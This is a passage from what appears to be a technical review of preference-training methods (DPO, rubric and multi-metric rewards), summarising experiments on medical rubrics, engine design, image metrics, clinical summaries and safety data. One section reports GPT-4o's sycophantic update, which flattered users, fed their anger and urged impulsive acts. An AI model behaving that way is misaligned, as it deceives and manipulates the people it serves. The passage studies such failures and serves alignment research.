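The overall rating had no explicit gate but did as well as ProRubric, so the benefit seems to come from no longer assigning points to each criterion separately. But even the best version recovered less than 40% of the loss in appropriateness relative to the untrained model. Missing criteria, which Mahmoud and colleagues emphasize, may explain part of the remaining loss. ProRubric also still adds its groups' scores together, and its answers were still about three times as long as the untrained model's. A language model, not physicians, judged appropriateness in all these comparisons.

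A weighted sum did not always lower appropriateness, which fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing. This may partly explain why sums beat gates in Huang and colleagues' experiments, where several benchmarks tested writing and conversation. Their medical benchmark was HealthBench, whose standard score can rise even when appropriateness falls.

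Other proposed fixes change how the criteria are counted. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats a rubric like an exam. The method estimates how difficult each criterion is and how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones, then finds the overall quality that best explains which criteria an answer passes and fails. Two answers with the same number of points can then get different rewards. In one training run per method with Qwen3.5-4B, the policy trained this way satisfied 1.7 percentage points more criteria than one trained on the ordinary weighted sum. The method assumes that better answers are more likely to satisfy each criterion, which isn't true of style in the example with four answers. The result also measures only rubric criteria, so it can't show whether the answers improved in other ways.

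*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step and scores all answers to a prompt on the rest. This makes it harder for a policy to earn a high reward with a fixed template. When the criteria have equal weights, though, an answer's average score over all subsets of a given size equals its score on the full list. An answer that makes up for bad advice with many easy points therefore still scores well on average.

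### Criteria with no preferred direction

Some criteria separate answers clearly but have little to do with which answer people prefer. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) found such criteria in *PReMISE* while building rubrics from human comparisons. Their method uses a language model to describe how the two answers in each pair differ, merges similar differences and favors those that come up often. Differences in length can come up often, but the longer answer may be preferred only about half the time.

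To remove such criteria, Roy and colleagues score both answers in each pair on every candidate criterion. They keep a criterion only if the preferred answer scores higher in a large enough share of the pairs it applies to. Judge models that used the filtered rubrics predicted human preferences on new pairs with 68.6% accuracy, up from 65.0%. These figures are averages over four datasets, three judge models and two prompting methods.

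On one of the datasets, the filter reduced the share of criteria that applied to a typical prompt from 58% to 34%. It may also discard criteria whose direction depends on the prompt. For example, brevity could be a virtue in a reply to a simple question and a fault in a detailed report, so the shorter response would be preferred about half the time overall. The smallest judge, with 32 billion parameters, did worse with the filtered rubric than with no rubric. Roy and colleagues tested only judges, so it is unknown how much a policy trained on the filtered rubrics would improve.

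### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal

Adding a criterion can also do harm by weakening the ones already in the score. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

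OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together reduced the influence of its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

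This can happen, for example, when the total is a weighted average. If a new signal gets 20% of the weight and the existing signals keep their weights relative to one another, each existing signal loses a fifth of its influence. A signal that once outweighed a pull toward flattery may no longer do so, especially if the new signal also rewards flattery. OpenAI has not published the weights.

Besides the ratings, the update included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own, but its early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI emphasized that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

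## Policies trained on one metric and on several

A fair comparison of policies trained on one metric and on several varies only the score used to rank the answers. It keeps the candidate answers, the number of pairs, the starting model and the training settings the same, and evaluates the trained policies with a measure other than the training score. Most published comparisons break at least one of these conditions, which can change the conclusion.

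### Six rankings of the same engine designs

In one set of runs in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, designs rocket engines for 3D printing. Each request sets a thrust, a mass budget and a maximum size, and the model answers with numbers that define the engine's shape. A design succeeds if it is feasible, meaning printable and small enough, and its mass is close to the budget.

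The model wrote 16 designs for each of 1,000 requests. A learned critic estimated how close each design's mass was to the budget and the log-odds that the design was feasible. Six rules combined these two estimates differently to rank the designs. For each request, each rule paired its four highest-ranked designs with its four lowest-ranked ones, which gave 4,000 pairs per rule from the same pool. DPO then ran on each set of pairs with the same settings and three random seeds. A solver that calculates mass and checks geometry, rather than the critic, graded the resulting policies on 1,000 new requests.

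In the table, the feasibility gap is the percentage of chosen designs that were feasible minus the percentage of rejected designs that were feasible, in percentage points. The mass gap is how much smaller the mass error was for chosen designs than for rejected ones, on a logarithmic scale. For the last column, the same critic-based rule picked one of 16 designs per request for each policy.

| Ranking rule | Feasibility gap | Mass gap | Feasible designs | Successful designs | Success, best of 16 |
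|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | 26% | 2.6% | 21% |
| Mass only | 3 | 0.84 | 45.1% | 19.0% | 51.9% |
| Equal-weight sum | 64 | 0.11 | 86.7% | 13.4% | 59.6% |
| Sum with log-probability of feasibility | 62 | 0.18 | 87.1% | 18.0% | 67.5% |
| Sum, feasibility weight 0.005 | 13 | 0.82 | 65.8% | 25.8% | 57.1% |
| Sum, feasibility weight 0.1 | 48 | 0.52 | 86.7% | 31.2% | 77.0% |
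| Gate | 48 | 0.63 | 80.4% | 31.1% | 75.8% |

The gate ranks every design that the critic gives at least a 50% chance of being feasible above all the others, and then ranks by mass. With the gate, 31.1% of designs were successful, compared with 13.4% with the equal-weight sum. Mass alone, the only single-requirement baseline, also beat the sum, with 19.0%.

The sum did badly because the log-odds of feasibility varied about ten times as much as the mass term. Its chosen designs were feasible far more often than its rejected ones, but their masses were almost as far off as those of the rejected designs. In effect, the policy was trained on feasibility alone. Whether the sum looks better than mass alone depends on how the two are evaluated, and it does look better when there are 16 designs to pick from.

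The weight of 0.005 came from a search over 13 weights on separate requests, where it most often put a successful design first. The researchers predicted that training on its pairs would nearly match the gate, but the trained policy fell 19 points short in the best-of-16 test. The search considered only the top of each ranking, while a preference pair also uses a design from the bottom. With this weight, 35% of the chosen designs and 22% of the rejected ones were feasible, so the pairs carried little information about feasibility. The chosen designs met both requirements slightly more often than the gate's did, 10.1% of the time against 8.9%, so their quality does not explain the shortfall.

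With a weight of 0.1, the sum separates the pairs about as well as the gate does on feasibility and nearly as well on mass. It matched the gate's results, even though only 15% of its pairs were also in the gate's set. A gate therefore has no advantage over a sum on this task, provided that the sum's weight produces pairs that differ clearly on both requirements. The results were similar in a later check with a 7-billion-parameter model, which reached 56.5% in the best-of-16 test with a weight of 0.05, 56.2% with the gate and 41.4% with the equal-weight sum.

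The trained policies also differed in how they used the request. The features that make an engine printable are much the same for every engine, and policies learned them whenever the pairs differed clearly on feasibility. The right mass depends on the budget in the request. The slope of mass against budget is 1 if a policy's designs get 10% heavier when the budget rises by 10%. This slope was 0.04 before training, 0.48 with the equal-weight sum, 0.73 with mass alone and 1.03 with the gate. The equal-weight sum taught the policy to adjust an engine's length to the available space, but the gate did not. Only the weight of 0.1 taught both adjustments.

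None of the six rankings accounted for whether an engine would survive a firing. When the researchers checked this with formulas for heat and stress, the gate's lead shrank. The best-of-16 success rate, now including survival, was 30% for the gate and 26% for the equal-weight sum. With the larger model the order reversed, with 20% for the gate and 23% for the sum. When the researchers added the survival check to the gate and trained again, the share of feasible designs that would survive rose from 40% to 55%, but the share of designs that met the original two requirements fell from 31.1% to 25.7%.

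### Where the gap closes

*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* required answers to the GSM8K mathematics problems to be both correct and boxed. A sum and a gate gave DPO training pairs with almost identical content. The chosen answers met both requirements 52.1% of the time with the sum and 52.0% with the gate, and the rejected answers did so 7.9% and 8.0% of the time. The trained policies succeeded 64.7% of the time with the sum and 64.2% with the gate, up from 30.2% before training.

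Most of that gain probably came from formatting. The share of boxed answers rose from 42% to 98%, while the share of correct answers rose only from 60.1% to 64.8%. If correctness had stayed at 60.1% and been unrelated to boxing, the increase in boxing alone would have brought the success rate to about 59%. A run that ranked answers only by whether they had a box could have tested this, but the experiment did not include such a run.

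The score also mattered less for the engines under GRPO than under DPO. With the equal-weight sum as the reward, 8.6% of designs succeeded, compared with 8.9% for the log-probability version, a difference that could be due to chance. The best-of-16 rates were 46.0% and 49.2%, respectively. This comparison did not include the gate itself.

In a preregistered test on another task, the lesson about weights did not carry over directly. Three small language models designed programs that detect heartbeats in electrocardiograms (ECGs) within limits on delay, computation and memory. The researchers chose one weight by how often it ranked a successful program first, the method that had failed for engines. They chose another by how well it separated pairs on both requirements according to the critic, a method that had led to weights near the successful ones for engines.

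The outcome reversed for Phi-4-mini, the only one of the three models with informative results. In the best-of-16 test, the first weight reached 71.9% and the gate 71.5%, while the second weight reached only 52.3%. The first weight's similar result to the gate is unsurprising because they shared 80% of their pairs, compared with 31% for the second weight. The second weight had looked balanced because the method measured each gap against the largest gap any weight could produce, which pushed the choice too far toward feasibility on this task.

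Giving the same fixed program in answer to every request meets 51.2% of the requests, only 1.1 points below the 52.3% figure. At least 97% of the valid answers from the second weight's policies were that program. Llama's gate-trained policies scored 50.7%, and in most of its runs with valid answers, those answers were also mainly the fixed program. Without this baseline, one might conclude that these policies had learned to satisfy half of the requests.

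### Votes and agreement among image metrics

Image generation is well suited to comparing training on one metric with training on several, because it has many automatic metrics that disagree. In *BalancedDPO*, Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, on pairs of images from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of human choices. They replaced the human labels with labels from four metrics. HPS and PickScore predict which image people will prefer, CLIP measures how well an image matches its prompt, and Aesthetic predicts visual appeal.

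Tamboli and colleagues propose labeling each pair by majority vote. In other runs, they used a single metric, a metric drawn at random at each step, or a sum with or without standardization. The table shows how often each trained model beat the original one on each metric. To compute these win rates, they generated five images per prompt with each model and compared the best scores.

| Labels from | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetic | Average |
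|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 89.9% | 49.5% | 56.9% | 14.5% | 52.7% |
| CLIP | 11.5% | 57.9% | 58.9% | 63.3% | 47.9% |
| PickScore | 80.5% | 58.3% | 43.8% | 47.8% | 57.6% |
| Aesthetic | 52.2% | 26.9% | 56.2% | 57.6% | 48.2% |
| Random metric | 83.8% | 56.2% | 49.2% | 38.0% | 56.8% |
| Raw sum | 69.7% | 31.7% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 52.1% |
| Standardized sum | 84.3% | 42.5% | 60.3% | 62.2% | 62.3% |
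| Majority vote | 85.2% | 78.5% | 64.3% | 69.4% | 74.3% |

Training on HPS gave the best HPS result, better than voting, but the model then lost to the original on visual appeal 85% of the time. Both results are what one would expect from a narrow metric. The PickScore result is harder to explain, because training on PickScore's labels made the model worse as measured by PickScore. This makes the run a weak baseline, since its poor results on other measures may have little to do with using only one metric.

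The large improvement appeared only when the method combined voting with updates to the reference policy. It replaces the reference policy with the current policy every 100 steps, which lets the model move further from where it started. When Tamboli and colleagues kept the vote but left the reference policy fixed, the average win rate was 56.2%. Updating the reference policy without the vote gave 58.6%, and ordinary DPO on human choices gave 59.3%.

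The evaluation uses the same four metrics whose votes labeled the training pairs. The win rates therefore show that voting does better than the alternatives on these metrics, but not that people would prefer the images.

In *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) provide a better test, because two of their six grading metrics, ImageReward and MPS, were not used for labeling. They used the same image generator and a newer version of the dataset, and gave each pair five labels, one from the human choice and one from each of the same four kinds of metric. Only about 18% of the pairs had no conflict between labels. Five independent coin flips would all match about 6% of the time, so the labels agree more often than they would by chance.

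Every run in the next table used ordinary DPO and the same number of pairs, about 180,000. The figures are win rates against the original model.

| Training pairs | ImageReward | MPS | Average of six metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, human labels | 62.6% | 68.1% | 66.7% |
| PickScore labels | 57.6% | 66.6% | 65.2% |
| HPS labels | 59.5% | 65.9% | 64.0% |
| Aesthetic labels | 59.5% | 66.0% | 64.1% |
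| CLIP labels | 58.9% | 63.2% | 63.3% |
| Only pairs without conflict | 79.2% | 76.6% | 78.7% |
| Only pairs with conflict | 56.6% | 61.9% | 59.0% |

Training on labels from a single metric worked slightly worse than training on human choices, and the four metrics gave similar results. Training on one metric therefore does not always cause the collapses seen in Tamboli and colleagues' single-metric runs. Keeping only the pairs without conflict helped far more than switching between label sources, and the gain also appeared on the two metrics not used for labeling.

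This result favors using several metrics, but the benefit may come mainly from filtering out close calls and labeling mistakes, rather than from each metric contributing a separate quality. When five labels agree, one image is probably much better than the other. Filtering with a single metric could do some of this by keeping only the pairs with the widest margins. Jang and colleagues did not test that, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of several criteria from the benefit of clearer pairs. ImageReward and MPS are also automatic metrics, and they may share biases with the metrics that labeled the data.

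### Random pairs as a control

Preference training can change a model even when the labels carry no information, for example by making it more likely to write answers like those in the dataset. A comparison with the untrained model can't separate this effect from the effect of the score. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes a training run on random pairs.

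Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct summarized patients' hospital stays from their records, writing eight candidate summaries per prompt. A verifier, a fine-tuned medical language model, compared each claim with the records and labeled it as supported, contradicted or not addressed. The verifier was unreliable on individual claims. Only about 29% of the claims it most confidently labeled as contradicted really were, though the base rate was 8%.

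The simplest informative score used only these labels. It gave a summary 1 point for each supported claim, −3 for each contradicted claim and −0.5 for each claim the records did not address, then divided the total by the number of claims. Such a score can favor short or vague summaries because they have fewer chances for error. The full score did not divide by the number of claims, and it added a reward for more claims, up to a limit, and penalties for repetition and boilerplate. The full method also required the two summaries in a pair to contain similar numbers of claims.

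Both methods also limited the number of apparent contradictions in the chosen summary and required at least one in the rejected summary. Another run used the full score without these limits. All four runs used the same 1,513 prompts, candidate summaries and DPO settings, with three seeds each. The verifier and GPT-4o, which had no part in building the pairs, checked the trained policies' summaries.

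| Pairs | Contradicted claims, verifier | Contradicted claims, GPT-4o | Supported claims per summary, GPT-4o | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.3% | 10.2% | 11.6 | 8.4% |
| Claim labels only | 1.6% | 8.6% | 12.4 | 9.0% |
| Full method | 1.3% | 7.4% | 13.1 | 1.8% |
| Full method without limits on contradictions | 2.0% | 7.1% | 13.9 | 0.8% |

For the untrained model, the verifier found 10.7% of claims contradicted and GPT-4o found 11.6%. Training on random pairs barely changed either figure, so most of the improvement in the other runs came from using the score to choose pairs. The verifier was noisy but still useful because it scored whole summaries with many claims, and the summaries in a pair differed widely. In the full method, the chosen summary had an average of 0.5 apparent contradictions and the rejected one had 4.8.

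The value of the extra criteria depends on which grader scores the summaries. When scored by the verifier that built the pairs, claim labels alone achieved nearly all of the full method's improvement over random pairs. When scored by GPT-4o, they achieved a little over half of it, and the summaries repeated themselves five times as much. Pairs built from claim labels alone also had a wider gap in apparent contradictions between chosen and rejected summaries (4.75 against 4.28), partly because the chosen summaries contained 1.6 fewer claims on average.

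Not every added rule helped. Removing the limits on contradictions slightly improved results as measured by GPT-4o, though the difference in contradicted claims was not statistically significant. The limits lowered the error rate mainly when it was measured by the same verifier that had supplied them.

Liu and colleagues also asked two researchers with experience in clinical text to compare 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which model wrote them. In 100 judgments, they preferred a policy trained with the full method to the untrained model by 56 to 18 for factual accuracy and by 47 to 20 for preserving important information. This is the only human evaluation among these experiments, but it didn't include policies trained on random pairs or a single score, so it can't show how much the extra criteria contributed. The gains were smaller on records from 1,000 patients in a newer dataset,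 where training reduced the share of claims in which GPT-4o found contradictions from 11.2% to 10.2%.

### What a single-metric baseline can show

One metric is enough if it measures the goal, or if adding other criteria would hardly change the preference pairs. Several metrics are more useful when success requires meeting all of them and the answer that scores best on one often scores poorly on another. Even then, the answers in the pairs have to differ on each criterion, or the composite score may behave like a single metric, as it did with the engines.

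A single-metric baseline can show whether the added criteria improve on that metric, as long as everything else is equal. Jang and colleagues' comparison also changes the model's input, which may account for some of the gain that seems to come from using several criteria. Their method adds an input that specifies which of the five labels each training image won, and at generation time this input is set to a win on all five. The method averaged 81.1% across the six metrics, 14 points more than ordinary DPO on human labels.

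But the method also adds new network components, a supervised warm-up stage and a way of steering generation toward winning images. When Jang and colleagues trained the same architecture on a single label, it averaged 73.5% with human choices and 75.4% with either PickScore or Aesthetic. More than half of the 14 points therefore came from changes that also work with one label. Using all five labels added about 6 points to the best single-label result. On ImageReward, which was not used to label the training data, it added about 5 points.

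An average across metrics can also hide the loss of one criterion. During training, the method randomly leaves out some of the labels so that easy criteria don't crowd out hard ones. Removing this step raised the win rate for visual appeal from 91.8% to 96.0% but lowered the win rate for matching the prompt from 57.6% to 49.2%, no better than the original model. The average dropped by only one point, although a user would notice an image that didn't match the prompt.

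A policy trained on several metrics may also beat one single-metric baseline without beating the best one. The engine experiment tested mass alone but not feasibility alone, and neither image experiment tried the widest margins of a single metric. Testing every criterion separately would fill the first gap, but choosing the best baseline by its test results would favor metrics that scored well by chance. The choice should use separate validation prompts and the same trusted measure used to evaluate the final policies.

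## What the chosen and rejected answers teach

In the rocket-engine experiment, policies learned a requirement only if the chosen and rejected designs differed on it. Policies can also learn differences that nobody intended. Suppose every chosen reply to the customer with the late parcel gives the parcel's status and uses bullet points, while every rejected reply does neither. Even though all the labels are right, a policy that only learns to add bullet points can reach the same low loss as one that learns to give the status, and bullet points are easier to learn.

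### The score behind a set of pairs

A short calculation shows which score a set of pairs implies. Suppose the chosen answers to a prompt come from one distribution, $p_+$, and the rejected answers come independently from another, $p_-$. For two answers $a$ and $b$, the dataset contains the pair with $a$ chosen in proportion to $p_+(a)\,p_-(b)$, and with $b$ chosen in proportion to $p_+(b)\,p_-(a)$. When the two meet, $a$ therefore wins with probability

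$$\frac{p_+(a)\,p_-(b)}{p_+(a)\,p_-(b) + p_+(b)\,p_-(a)} = \sigma\big(s(a) - s(b)\big), \qquad s(y) = \log\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with $s$ as the score. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove this result and a converse: any preferences of Bradley–Terry form could have come from two independent sources like these. An answer gets a high score if it is more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones, whatever the reason. As Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) show in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then

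$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose 60% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected ones are helpful, while 90% of chosen answers and 10% of rejected ones have bullet points, and the two features are unrelated within each group. Helpfulness then raises an answer's score by 0.8, and bullet points raise it by 4.4. By this score, an unhelpful answer with bullet points beats a helpful one without them 97% of the time.

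The calculation fails if the two answers in a pair depend on each other, for instance when someone writes the chosen answer by editing the rejected one. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit such pairs. Yet editing is the most direct way to make two answers differ only in the intended respect. When the model doesn't fit, training still finds the closest Bradley–Terry score. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when the model didn't fit and 2.8 points when it did.

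### How much of the difference is intended

*DCRM* proposes a way to estimate how much of the difference between two answers is worth learning. The name stands for distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\text{DCRM}(y_c, y_r) = \frac{\sigma\big(r(y_c) - r(y_r)\big) - \tfrac12}{e + p + 1}.$$

The numerator grows with the reward model's margin between the two answers, which stands in for the intended difference. The denominator measures the total difference in two ways. The edit distance $e$ is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one answer into the other. The probability distance $p$ is the absolute difference between the two answers' log-probabilities under the reference policy. A pair scores well if its answers are similar overall but the reward model clearly prefers one of them.

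The experiments used DPO to train small chat models on the same 60,000 prompts, and only the sources of the answers and labels differed. The table shows average DCRM (times 100,000) and length-corrected win rates (in percent) on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with GPT-4's.

| Source of answers | Winner | DCRM, LLaMA-2 7B | Win rate | DCRM, Llama 3.2 1B | Win rate |
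|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | 12.6 | – | 14.2 |
| The policy itself | Reward model's choice | 4.5 | 22.4 | 7.5 | 22.8 |
| Gemma 2 | Reward model's choice | 2.9 | 15.9 | 3.2 | 24.6 |
| Mistral | Reward model's choice | 1.6 | 15.5 | 1.7 | 19.4 |
| Gemma 2 and Mistral | Reward model's choice | 1.1 | 14.1 | 1.2 | 20.0 |
| Gemma 2 and Mistral | Always Gemma 2 | 0.4 | 13.3 | 0.4 | 10.3 |

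Over a larger set of training runs, DCRM had a moderate correlation of 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward margin alone and about −0.5 for each of the two distances. The reward model also helped choose most of the pairs, so DCRM depends on the reward model being right.

DCRM can also be used to pick pairs from a pool of answers. With LLaMA-2's own answers, picking the pair with the highest DCRM for each prompt gave a win rate of 22.4%. Dropping the reward margin from the formula lowered this to 14.8%, by far the largest drop in the ablation. Without the margin, the rule picks the two most similar answers, which removes the intended differences along with the unintended ones. Dropping the probability distance gave 22.1%. Dropping the edit distance raised the win rate to 24.0%, but results on a harder benchmark, Arena-Hard, got worse.

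Picking the widest reward margin also gave 22.4%, so the two distances added almost nothing in this setting. LLaMA-2's own answers are probably so alike that even the pair with the widest margin contains few irrelevant differences. The distances helped more elsewhere. With Mistral's answers, for example, selecting by DCRM raised LLaMA-2's win rate from 15.5% to 17.4%.

To see what the policies had learned, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences between two answers. In pairs of LLaMA-2's own answers, 42% of these differences were improvements in a relevant quality such as helpfulness or truthfulness, compared with 36% in pairs where Gemma 2 always won. The gap was wider when GPT-4o-mini compared answers from before and after training, with 30% for the policy trained on its own answers and 19% for the one trained to prefer Gemma 2. Gemma 2's answers contained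 more emojis than Mistral's, and the policy trained to prefer them also began to use more emojis.

### Safety training with one model or several

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that pairs from several models can make a model less safe, even though they contain more varied answers and often wider score gaps than pairs from one model. The researchers trained six open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on pairs for the same 10,000 safety-related prompts. GPT-4o then graded each model's answers to 100 adversarial requests for harmful content. The table shows the percentage of answers that received the most harmful grade.

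| Model | Own answers | Answers from six models | Answers from eleven models | GPT-4o's answer over own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10 | 39 | 25 | 53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 26 | 30 | 56 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 30 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 3 | 17 | 5 | 52 |
| Qwen2 7B | 27 | 45 | 30 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29 | 40 | 39 | 66 |

In the first three columns of results, a reward model picked the best and worst answers. In the last column, GPT-4o's answer always won, even if the model's own answer was safer, so mistaken labels may explain some of the harm. The two pools don't have this problem, yet they still did worse than the model's own answers in all six cases. With only 100 requests, a few of those differences could be due to chance. But on a cruder, keyword-based measure of harm, the pool of eleven models matched or beat the model's own answers every time.

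Wang and colleagues think the chosen and rejected answers in mixed pairs are too easy to tell apart. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier separated the chosen and rejected answers nearly perfectly. A policy can then lower the loss by imitating GPT-4o's style, without learning which requests to refuse. Across all the datasets, the trained models were safest when the classifier could separate the answers moderately well. When it could barely separate them, the pairs probably contained too little information about safety.

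The shortcut remains unidentified. Wang and colleagues tried to remove three candidates from a dataset that paired human-chosen answers with the model's own. Training on the original dataset had given a harmful-answer rate of 51%. The rate was 49% after they matched the answers' average length, 60% after they cleaned up formatting, and 53% after they matched the answers' relevance to the prompt.

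On five general benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the choice of source changed each model's average score by at most about two points. A team that checked only these benchmarks would have missed the loss of safety.

### Learning from two weak answers

If a policy learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, neither has to be good. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a pair of weak answers can improve a stronger model, as long as one is better than the other in a useful way.

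Their simplest test measures quality by the number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per answer before training. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. But after DPO on pairs where the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two, the model wrote 81.1 per answer, making nearly every word a heading. DPO with two headings in the chosen answer and three in the rejected one lowered the number to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged.

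The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 that the Allen Institute for AI had trained to follow instructions. The institute's own preference data for this model used answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters and about \$10,000 worth of GPT-4o ratings. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used only small models to write the answers. They labeled the larger model's answer in each pair as chosen, as in the Olmo 3 data. The table shows averages over eleven benchmarks.

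| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Trained policy's average |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | – | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets did as well as the expensive one. The policy trained on it leads by 0.4 points, but without AlpacaEval the two policies tie at 66.1.

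These results seem at odds with the *DCRM* experiment in which Gemma 2's answer was always labeled the winner over Mistral's, since both methods pick the winner by which model wrote it. The results probably differ because the two Qwen models write in much the same style, so quality accounts for more of the difference between their answers. The size-based labels also seem more accurate, since GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of Geng and colleagues' labels, while the reward model in the *DCRM* experiment preferred Gemma 2's answer only about 70% of the time. Replacing the size-based labels with GPT-4o's gave an average of 62.9, so correcting the remaining disagreements didn't help.

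Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their claim for logistic regression, a simple classifier described by a vector of weights. A classifier's accuracy depends on the angle between its vector and the correct one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of this angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Training pushes the student toward the better teacher's labels and away from the worse teacher's. The student improves if

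$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \times \text{overlap},$$

where the overlap measures how far the push points in the direction of the student's existing errors. The left side is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, however bad both are. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so the overlap is usually tiny. Training must still stop in time, before the student absorbs the teachers' errors. Language models that learned from similar text may well share errors, in which case the overlap would not be small.

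### Do chosen answers have to be good?

Pan and colleagues started from the same Tülu model but concluded that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. They used a reward model to grade several answers per prompt, then built datasets that varied the chosen answers' quality and the margin separately. Before preference training, the model's AlpacaEval win rate was 12.7%.

| Average score of chosen answers | Average margin | Win rate |
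|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

Throughout the table, the win rate rises with the quality of the chosen answers. With margins of about 3.5, better chosen answers raised the win rate by 8.7 points. Widening the margin while keeping the same chosen answers raised it by only 0.8 or 1.4 points.

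The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. Even the worst dataset in the table raised the win rate by almost nine points, so poor chosen answers did not prevent learning. Geng and colleagues trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average margin between the answers widened to about 0.55, then leveled off. Better chosen answers also helped until the model that wrote them was about as good as the starting policy. Pan and colleagues' results fit this pattern if all their margins were wide enough and their worse chosen answers were below the starting policy's level. This is plausible because the answers came from UltraFeedback, which contains many from older models. But the two experiments measured quality on different scales, so this explanation remains a guess.

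The formula for the DPO optimum also helps to reconcile them. Suppose the quality of the chosen answers, the rejected answers and the reference policy's answers follows three bell curves of equal width, with averages $\mu_c$, $\mu_r$ and $\mu_0$. The log-ratio of chosen to rejected answers then rises in a straight line with quality, and the target policy's average quality is

$$\mu_0 + \frac{\mu_c - \mu_r}{\beta}.$$

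Only the gap between the chosen and rejected answers matters here, so two weak answers can push a policy beyond both of them. Pan and colleagues argue that chosen answers set a ceiling, but they use the case where $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference policy, for which the formula gives exactly $\mu_c$. In practice $\beta$ is often much smaller, which puts the target far beyond the chosen answers. Whether a real policy gets there depends on whether moving in the same direction still improves answers outside the range of the data. The model that turned nearly every word into a heading shows how far such extrapolation can go.

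What happens early in training depends on who wrote the answers. The first DPO update on a pair is proportional to

$$\nabla\log\pi(y_c) - \nabla\log\pi(y_r).$$

The average of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ over a policy's own samples is zero because probabilities sum to one. If the rejected answers come from the current policy, their term therefore vanishes on average and the update amounts to imitating the chosen answers, so better chosen answers help. Pan and colleagues tested this with the best UltraFeedback answers as the chosen ones. DPO with rejected answers from the current policy reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain imitation.

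If the chosen answers come from the policy instead, their term vanishes and the policy learns by moving away from the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues tried something close to this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a related 3-billion-parameter model. The model's average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the preference lowered it to 63.2.

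Studies still disagree about how much it helps to improve chosen answers that are already better than the policy's. Geng and colleagues found little benefit. GPT-4o rated the chosen answers in the Tülu 3 data 4.44 out of 5 and those from Qwen 3B only 3.98, but training on Qwen's answers gave a higher AlpacaEval win rate, 36.1% against 32.8%. In Pan and colleagues' study, better chosen answers helped most on AlpacaEval, where they added 8.7 points. They added about 3 points on tests of knowledge and instruction following and less than 1 point on school mathematics.

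Training can also fail when the chosen answers are better than the rejected ones. Training the Tülu model to prefer answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from the 14- or 32-billion one left it worse than before. Geng and colleagues suggest that this happened because even the rejected answers were much better than anything the Tülu model could write itself, and DPO was lowering their probability.

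### Which pairs to keep

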